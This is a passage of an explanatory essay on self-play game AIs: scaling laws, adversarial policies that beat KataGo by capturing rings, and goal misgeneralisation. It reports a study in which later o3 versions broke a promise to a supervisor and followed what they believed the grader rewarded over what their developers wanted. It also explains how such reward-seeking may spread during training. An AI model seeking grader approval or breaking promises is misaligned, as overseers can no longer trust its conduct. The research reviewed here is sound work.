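- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's win. If people had been copying such games, their moves would no longer count as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

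Memorisation therefore can't be the whole explanation. It is unclear whether trying new moves made the players better, or whether studying with programs improved both separately. KataGo's ratings are also biased towards the general style of self-play programs. If professionals adopted that style, KataGo would rate their moves more highly even where the style is only a matter of taste.

### A new result from human text

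AlphaGo used self-play as well as human games, so move 37 doesn't show whether a system can find something new without playing itself. Mathematics is a better test because a proof has no opponent. In December 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously (point for point, without tearing) also matches it smoothly (without creases). The model found a space that matches it continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the proof checker Lean accepted the proof of one such counterexample, and the accompanying papers extend the result to infinitely many.

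Unlike AlphaZero, OpenAI's language models start by learning from human text, and one model's apparent disproof of the smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture draws heavily on human ideas. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains that the model gave two proofs. One uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich, and follows a research programme that Morrison helped develop. The other uses monopoles and has been checked in Lean. The result was new, even though at least one proof used existing mathematical concepts. It was also already affecting mathematicians' work, as Morrison had begun a Lean version of the unchecked proof and was inviting others to join.

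This is enough to reject the claim that only a system free of human data can go beyond what people know. It doesn't show that human text is sufficient, since developers usually add reinforcement learning, which may have mattered a great deal. Neither the proof nor move 37 needed human approval to succeed, because the rules of Go determine who wins and Lean checks whether a proof is valid, however odd the idea behind it looks.

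Training on human text makes it harder to tell where a model's idea came from. After an earlier OpenAI proof, a mathematician named Wood told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that very similar ideas were already in the literature and that the model hadn't credited them. We know AlphaZero found the Berlin Defence for itself, but a language model that uses a known technique may have worked it out again or taken it from its training text.

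## What can be predicted: strength, moves and weaknesses

Researchers can forecast quite well how strong a self-taught program will become, but they can't foresee most of the moves it will play. They can also miss serious weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, had been in use for three years before anyone found that a very weak player could beat it. Self-play affects the prediction of strength, moves and weaknesses differently.

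### How strong a program will be

A scaling law is a formula that relates a system's performance to the resources spent on training it. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, fitted one to Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and played 2,800 saved versions against one another. Between random play and perfect play, the best rating for a given amount of computation roughly follows

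$$\text{Elo}=510\log_{10}C-430\,n-4400$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, $n$ is the length of the board's side, and a rating of 0 means perfect play. On a 9 × 9 board, the formula reaches 0 at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. A network trained with a tenth of that would be rated −510 and would win about 5% of its games against a perfect player. Each extra row and column multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by about seven.

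A formula fitted only to small boards also predicted the results on larger ones, and the prediction improved quickly as Jones added more board sizes. The curves were smooth, though Jones had wondered whether strength might jump if the network suddenly learned a key idea.

Jones estimates that a player with twice its opponent's training computation wins about two-thirds of the games (the formula itself gives 71%). A very simple model, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation and the highest number wins, also gives two-thirds. Jones considers this agreement a coincidence unless it turns up in other games.

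It didn't quite turn up in the next two. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, studied Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which each turn ends with a player rotating a quarter of the board. They found that the expected score of player $i$ against player $j$ follows

$$E_i=\frac{1}{1+(X_j/X_i)^{\alpha}}$$

where $X$ is the amount of some resource and $\alpha$ measures how much that resource matters.

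| Resource | $\alpha$ in Connect Four | $\alpha$ in Pentago | Score with twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the network | 0.88 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Training computation | 0.55 | 0.55 | 59% |

The figures for size assume that each network trains long enough to reach its potential, and those for computation assume a network of the best size for the budget. The exponents for the two games are almost the same, although a Pentago player can have 288 possible moves and a Connect Four player at most seven. But Jones's Hex results correspond to an exponent of about 1.3 for computation, and Neumann and Gros don't know why it is so much higher. The law seems to take the same form in different games, but its numerical values have to be measured in low-compute trial runs of the game in question.

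Self-play makes this kind of forecast easier in one respect, because the program generates its own games and never runs out of data, which leaves computation as the main limit.

The laws break down at perfect play, where strength stops rising. The largest Connect Four networks came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. The laws can also fail well short of perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that in checkers and in Oware, an African game of capturing seeds, larger networks were stronger up to a certain size and weaker beyond it. Both games remove pieces until few are left, so many different games reach the same few endings, which then appear very often in the training data. In Oware, the larger networks judged the endings more accurately and the openings less accurately. The gain does not make up for the loss, because search can handle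 a nearly empty board by itself. The largest network learned the early positions and then partly forgot them. The repeated endings can't be the whole explanation, though, because leaving the late positions out of training did not solve the problem.

### Which moves it will play

Someone who correctly expects a program to win usually can't say how. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that authors can't really write characters much smarter than themselves. If you could predict every move a grandmaster would make, you could play as well as the grandmaster. As a player gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its moves but more sure of the result.

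Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) illustrates this with an imaginary chess player who chooses each move at random, using the probabilities you would honestly assign to Garry Kasparov's possible moves. You can predict this player's moves about as well as Kasparov's, yet you would expect Kasparov to win and the imitator to lose. Your confidence in Kasparov therefore comes from believing that he picks moves because they lead to a win, not from knowing which moves he will pick. For a trained program, that belief needs its own support, since a reward for winning doesn't guarantee that the program pursues wins in every situation.

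Vingean uncertainty applies to any strong player, however it learned. To see what self-play adds, we can compare self-taught programs with Maia, a chess program that McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues built to play like people and described in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Maia is a set of nine networks similar in design to AlphaZero's. Each learned by imitation from 12 million online games between players of about the same rating, and the nine ratings range from 1100 (a casual player) to 1900 (a strong club player). Each network predicts the move that a person with its rating would make, without searching.

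Maia's predictions were right between 46% and 52% of the time, and each network did best on players close to the rating it had trained on. Stockfish and the self-taught Leela Chess Zero got no higher than about 46%. Weakening them didn't help much, because weakened engines don't make the same mistakes as weak human players. Maia does, so an experienced chess teacher could probably predict many of its errors.

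The gap is modest, as it was between the human-trained and self-taught networks in Go. Maia is also not accurate enough to predict a whole game, since a predictor that is right half the time gets ten moves in a row right about once in 1,000 attempts.

One easy way to predict a program's moves is to run a copy of it. Vingean uncertainty affects people who have to work out the moves for themselves, but not an attacker who has a copy.

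### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used such a copy to train an opponent for KataGo. Their attacker learned much as AlphaZero does, with two changes. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

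The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a hand-written rule against early passing, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They then trained a second attacker in the same way against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late.

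The attack also works on KataGo without the patch. More search helps KataGo, but not enough.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations per move. A move with ten million simulations takes over an hour on a good home computer.

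The attacker plays badly and loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, at a level of play where Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture suggests that cycles should be small. They also show a limit of the scaling laws, which measure strength in Elo points. A 97.3% win rate would put the attacker about 620 points above KataGo, while its losses to amateurs would put it far below. No single rating can fit both results, so a forecast of a program's rating is little help in predicting how it will do against an opponent that is looking for its weaknesses.

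People can also use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose.

### Three attempted defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting some of the training games, 0.08% at first, from positions that contained such rings. By May 2023, the old attacker was losing almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved network. It won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings.

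*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first of the two, the researchers trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network is convolutional, and they wanted to know whether its small local filters caused the weakness.

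| Defence | New attacker | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Captures rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Captures rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
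| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Captures rings | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences partly worked. In the nine-round experiment, each hardened version of KataGo soon won over 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on, and the separately trained attacker hardly ever won once KataGo searched more. But every defence failed against some new attacker, and attacks often took little computation. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defender. To a human player, the new rings look only slightly different from the old ones and are no harder to deal with.

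The "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocks the recapture.

KataGo's design has changed since those tests. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that its strongest network is now a transformer and is better at reading complicated fights. No one seems to have published a test of the ring attack against it yet. The result for the earlier vision transformer suggests that the new design alone won't stop the attack, although the new network is much stronger.

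In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo in a public match. He lost the first game badly and won the next two, according to Kang's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수* (2026). Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game. In the second game Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up.

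That is ordinary good play with a head start, and it is what we would expect given KataGo's strength, but Pelrine's win is not. The best player in the world needed two extra stones to win narrowly on points in the second game, whereas someone who knew about the rings could give KataGo nine extra stones and still win.

### Strong play and perfect play

Nobody knows the best move in most Go positions, so an attacker can reveal some of KataGo's mistakes but can't count them all. In simpler games, a computer can calculate the right moves exactly. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained players with AlphaZero's method on two such games and checked their moves against a solver.

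The two games were Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square from a rectangular bar of chocolate and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. The player who has to take the poisoned top-left square loses. On a square board, the first player can win by leaving only the top row and the left column, then copying each of the opponent's moves from one to the other. There is no such simple trick for a general rectangle.

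The self-taught players made no mistakes on square Chomp boards in the games the researchers examined. On non-square boards and in Connect Four, every player made at least one mistake in every game. The researchers also trained a second set of players with an extra term in the error formula that rewarded agreement with the solver.

| Game | Self-play only: correct moves | Self-play only: perfect games | With solver's help: correct moves | With solver's help: perfect games |
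|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

In rectangular Chomp, the self-taught players went wrong on the first move. The solver's help fixed this completely on the larger board, so the network was capable of playing those games perfectly, but self-play had failed to teach it to. The players that had this help still chose the right move in only 83% of randomly generated positions on that board. They had learned to handle the positions that good play leads to, and were less reliable in others.

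These results seem to conflict with those for Neumann and Gros's Connect Four players, which were almost as strong as a perfect solver. The difference is probably partly due to the measure. The solver ranks a quick win above a slow one, so some of the "mistakes" may be moves that still win. Agreement with a solver is also a much stricter test than game results, because a mistake doesn't change the result if the opponent fails to exploit it. The training runs differed too.

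In self-play, the opponent often fails to win positions it should win. Kong and colleagues counted 814 Connect Four positions that the player to move should have lost against correct play, but that player went on to win 117 of them. Each such game trains the network to rate a losing position as good, and an opponent that is a copy of the same network is unlikely to correct the error.

### Whether self-play causes the blind spots

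In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu attributes the network's weakness with rings partly to their rarity in self-play. Self-play explores ordinary capturing races fairly well, Wu writes, but what the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings. Rings also come in a huge number of varieties, depending on their size, contents and surroundings. Each attacker probably finds one or two weak spots among many, which would explain why fixing one leaves the others.

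Several results fit this account. Neumann and Gros found that the network's estimates of Connect Four positions got worse the less often those positions came up in training, even though the rarer positions were easier for a conventional solver. Training on rings cured KataGo's weakness to the original attack, and AlphaZero learned to solve nearly all of the misleading chess puzzles once its self-play games started from them. In both cases the learning method could handle the positions, but ordinary self-play hadn't supplied enough of them.

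The "gift" attack complicates this explanation because it uses an arrangement of stones that is fairly common in normal games. The arrangement is harmless there, since superko almost never matters. Wu found that the network's output in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the superko rule was in force. The network seems to have learned the usual case so thoroughly that it misses the exception. More examples of the arrangement would not help unless they included the exception.

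The other main suspected cause was the network's architecture. The ring itself clearly matters. In *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reports that in many positions the misjudgement disappears if someone edits the board to break the ring and leaves the rest of the fight intact. Wu suspected that a convolutional network judges a group by a local procedure, something like following the stones and counting empty points until the group ends. A ring has no end, so the count could go wrong. But Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer, which doesn't depend on local filters, had the same weakness. It even lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

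Limited search can't be the root of the problem either, because losses still occur at ten million simulations per move. Search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so if the network is wrong about all of them, looking further ahead helps only once the search gets close to the capture. Deeper search works better against the "gift" attack, where the damage is two or three moves away.

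Systems that never used self-play provide the best evidence against blaming it alone for blind spots. Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and language models also fail badly when someone designs inputs to fool them. Image classifiers typically learn from pictures that people have labelled, with no opponent. So neural networks can have blind spots without self-play, and training on human data doesn't prevent them.

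Self-play more likely determines where the blind spots are. A network learns rules that work on the positions it sees, and some of those rules fail on other positions. In self-play, these are positions that neither copy tends to create, while for a network trained on human games they would be positions that people tend to avoid. Training an attacker against a Go network that had learned only from human games would test this directly. Rings are probably rare in human games too, so that network might fail in the same way.

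If the problem is a lack of varied opponents, a league like AlphaStar's, with players trained to find weaknesses, might do better than self-play. Both Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest this. The nine-round defence was a small version of the idea, with one attacker at a time. The difficulty is the computation needed to find the attacks, which was 18 times as much as learning to stop them took.

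## Whether the trained system pursues the goal it was trained for

KataGo's mistakes about rings are errors of judgement. Its network estimates a 99% chance of winning in a game KataGo is about to lose, but the program still chooses the moves it rates most likely to win. A system could also fail in a different way, by playing skilfully towards something other than its training goal. Whether a system is evolved or designed matters most for this second kind of failure, because the best-known reason to expect it is a comparison with human evolution.

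### The argument from human evolution

Natural selection favoured people whose genes spread, yet hardly anyone cares how common their genes become. People care about food, company, sex and avoiding pain, and for most of human history pursuing these tended to result in surviving children. The link is weaker now that people use contraception and buy sweeteners that taste like sugar but provide almost no energy. If selection for one thing produced minds that value other things, training a network on one goal might produce a network that pursues other goals.

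Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the argument its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what a system is optimised for from what the system itself optimises. A designer optimises a bottle cap to keep water in, for example, but the cap itself doesn't optimise anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it, and they call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser. In their comparison, evolution is the training process and the human brain is the mesa-optimiser. Plants are more like the bottle cap, since they follow fixed responses that evolution selected.

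Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They also give reasons that don't depend on it.

- Training may not distinguish between two goals. If every door in a set of training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to reach red things. Nobody would notice until it met a blue door.
- A substitute goal can be cheaper to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain gets the same result with no calculation.
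- A substitute goal can be simpler to specify. Early humans could see food but not DNA, so a desire to spread DNA would have required an inborn idea of what DNA is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the comparison with evolution central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that modern AI is grown rather than crafted, because its behaviour comes from billions of small adjustments to numbers that nobody can interpret. They expect this process to produce systems with strange preferences. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they consider loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

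"Grown" is a fair description of AlphaZero's weights. It doesn't describe the rules, the reward or the search, all of which people wrote.

### Whether evolution is the right comparison

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to using human evolution to forecast AI. Pope is disputing the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly outrun the training process, much as human civilisation outran evolution, but the main objection also applies to predictions about goals.

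Evolution selects genes, which set up a brain's learning rules and its built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness, but don't specify what the brain will learn. An animal goes through an enormous number of learning steps in its life and loses almost all of that learning when it dies, while selection slightly shifts the mix of genes. At every training step, gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce the behaviour.

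If Pope is right, a training run resembles one person's learning during life, and the counterpart of evolution is the engineers' work on the learning method. AlphaZero fits this analogy well, since engineers revised the method between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, as evolution revises genes, and each self-play run then set the network's weights. The gap between genetic fitness and human values would therefore be weak evidence about the gap between AlphaZero's reward and what its network learns. A child who tries ice cream and comes to like it has learned what the brain's reward system reinforced. Evolution could not have selected against that taste in our ancestors, because they had no ice cream.

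One answer is that some learning does outlive the animal, as when young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching older ones, but this only softens the contrast. A better answer is that people don't simply pursue their brain's reward either. Someone can refuse a drug while fully believing it would feel wonderful. So learning within a lifetime also produces goals that differ from the signal that shaped them, and Pope's preferred comparison doesn't remove the problem. Rejecting every comparison in which the mechanisms differ would also be too strict, since few would remain.

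Pope's objection is strong against using humans to estimate how likely a mismatch is. Humans are a single case, and evolution shaped their behaviour only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues concede part of this, noting that evolution has to specify a brain through the limited information in DNA, while deep learning sets each weight directly. The objection doesn't affect the red-doors example, which requires only a training process that judges a system by its results.

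### The goal built into AlphaZero's search

Hubinger and colleagues use chess, shogi and Go as examples of tasks where a system has to search for itself. They explain why with a toy model, in which the total optimisation behind each decision is

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

- $P$ is the amount of optimisation done in training.
- $N$ is the number of situations that each need a different policy.
- $x$ is the amount that the trained system does for itself in each situation.
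- $f(x)$ is the part of $P$ needed to produce a system that can do $x$.

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and $f(x)$ is $10x$. If there is one situation, a system that does no optimising of its own gets 1,000, and one with $x=100$ gets 100. If there are 1,000 situations, the first system gets 1 in each and the second still gets 100 in each. Varied tasks therefore favour systems that search, and few tasks are as varied as chess.

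AlphaZero's engineers wrote its search algorithm by hand, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to reduce the benefit of the network developing a search of its own. Because the search is handwritten, we also know what it optimizes for.

The goal enters AlphaZero's search in two ways. When a line of play reaches the end of the game, the program scores it by the rules, and training cannot change that score. When a line stops earlier, as most do in the middle of a game, the value network gives a learned estimate of the result, which can be wrong.

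Suppose the network has learned to overrate capturing a queen, and in one position the capture lets the opponent force checkmate a few moves later. The first simulation of the capture returns 0.9. The next three follow the line to checkmate, and each returns −1. The capture's average is now −0.53, so the search turns to other moves. If the checkmate were too deep for the search to reach, the average would stay near 0.9 and AlphaZero would take the queen.

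Suppose AlphaZero misjudges a position and captures a queen, allowing checkmate. More search would make it decline the capture, because the score for losing would replace the faulty estimate. A program that valued queens for their own sake would take the queen even after its search had found the checkmate. More search can therefore distinguish a mistaken estimate of the goal from a different goal, at least in positions where the search can reach the end of the game.

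Hubinger and colleagues point out that training the value network to predict results also has an advantage, because it pushes the network to predict accurately even where a wrong prediction would happen to produce good play. They add that its predictions remain uncertain in unfamiliar situations. KataGo's blind spots are an example.

AlphaZero's built-in goal is also narrow. Its search considers only legal moves, so it never considers distracting the opponent or preventing someone from switching the computer off. The systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares can act in the outside world. AlphaZero is weak evidence about those systems because its harmlessness in this respect comes as much from its limited options as from its goal.

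### Winning by half a point

A known reward can make some behaviour predictable even when the individual moves aren't. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, and a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. We can therefore predict that it will give up points to make a win more certain.

Suppose the system can choose between two moves. An attack wins by 20 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 20. A solid move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point.

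| | Attack | Solid move |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin, in points | 16 | 0.45 |
| Average reward (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) | 0.8 | 0.9 |

AlphaGo's reward depended on whether it won, not on the margin, so it favoured solid moves where a player who wanted more points would attack. AlphaGo's play fits this prediction. When comfortably ahead, it often made moves that gave away points without endangering the win. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point in the first game of their match.

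AlphaGo's close games are useful evidence on the evolutionary argument because points are an obvious substitute goal, being easy to count and correlated with winning. If AlphaGo had acquired a substitute goal, as humans acquired a taste for sugar, maximizing points would have been one of the most likely. That didn't happen, probably because the value network learned to predict wins and the search used those predictions to choose moves. However, the close games can't rule out subtler substitutes.

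### The agent that ran past the coin

Many trained agents have no search that checks results. Their network takes in the situation and outputs an action, and the reward affects them only through the weights it shaped during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed what can happen to such an agent in CoinRun, a simple video game.

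The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

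Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but seems to use them for a different goal. An agent that simply failed, for example by falling into a pit, would show a loss of capability. The reward was correct, since it had always been for the coin. As with the red doors, nothing in training had favoured going for the coin over going to the right-hand end.

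The network had a policy and a value output, much like AlphaZero's, and they learned different substitutes for the intended goal. The value output was highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no measurable difference to it. The policy had learned to go right, and when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, past the point that the value output rated highest.

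Nothing in the CoinRun agent checked whether reaching the coin or running past it earned the real reward. An AlphaZero-style search through the game's true rules would have done so, scoring a sequence of moves that reached the coin 10 and one that ran past it 0. Both networks learned by gradient descent from a reward, so the difference between the two systems in this hypothetical comparison is the search, which AlphaZero's engineers designed.

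Agents in two more experiments learned other substitutes for the intended goal. One, trained to reach a yellow line in a maze, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. This is close to the human case, because the agent had come to pursue the means instead of the end.

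The CoinRun failure is easy to prevent once someone knows about it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level. The original failure was also only partial, since the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

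Later work has looked for rules that predict which substitute goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the features that stand out most drive what agents pursue.

### Models that follow the grader

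Language models are now trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores their answers. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

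*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that on tests designed to detect reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model mentioned graders in 30 to 32% of cases but acted to please them in 39 to 42%. The study didn't rely on the model's written reasoning. It also didn't just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models may recognise this as a test.

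Instead, they trained the model on invented articles and textbooks that treated a false claim as fact.

1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train one on documents in which the grader rewards a feature, such as a certain way of writing loops in code, while the developer prefers the opposite.
3. Train the other on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and count how often each uses the feature.

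The measure is the difference between the two rates:

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

$f$ is the feature, $\neg f$ is its opposite, $G$ is the grader's preference, and $D$ is the developer's. If the documents only made the feature more noticeable, both copies would use it more and the gap would stay near zero. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's.

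Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that targeted capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
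|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late version's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it thought the grader preferred. On 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour also tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other pairs, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

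The researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. Another version of the model, which had learned to cheat on tests for reward, had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

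The results don't describe the o3 that the public used, since OpenAI's released models also go through safety training. The trend varied from test to test, and the early version broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project by a participant in an AI safety course, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning and did not replicate the effect. A single project on a different model can't overturn the o3 results, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

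The o3 results also differ from what the comparison with evolution suggests. Humans pursue the substitutes and mostly ignore genetic fitness, which selection rewarded. The late version of o3 followed the reward, or what it believed the reward to be, at the expense of what its developers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues treat a mismatch between a system's own goal and its training objective as a separate problem from a mismatch between that objective and what people intended. Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval in itself from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, so o3 could have had both problems.

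AlphaZero largely avoids the second one. The rules of chess score its games, and winning by those rules is what its engineers wanted.

### Why such traits spread

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask why reinforcement learning makes some traits of a model more common. They introduce trait selection decomposition, a framework that measures the separate training pressures that raise or lower a trait's frequency. They tested it on several training set-ups and models. Like Frank's law, the framework describes a system without offspring in terms of selection.

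*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. As a simplified example, suppose a model can succeed at each task either through a habit specific to that task or through a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Each habit starts out 1,000 times as likely as the general strategy, and each training step multiplies the weight of whatever works on that task by 1.01. After 1,000 steps on one task, both have grown equally, so the habit is still 1,000 times as likely. With 100 steps on each of ten tasks, each habit grows 2.7-fold, but the general strategy gains on all ten tasks, grows about 21,000-fold, and ends up nearly eight times as likely as any one habit.

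*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with a toy mathematical model in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, even if it starts out very unlikely. The simplified calculation assumes that this general strategy works equally well on every task, which may not be true of real models.

This only seems to conflict with CoinRun, where more variety in training corrected the agent's goal. In both cases, variety weakens habits that work in only some settings and strengthens the pursuit of whatever accompanies reward in all of them. In CoinRun that was the coin, which the researchers wanted the agent to collect. For a language model it may be the grader's approval, which matches the developers' wishes only as far as they wrote those wishes into the grader.
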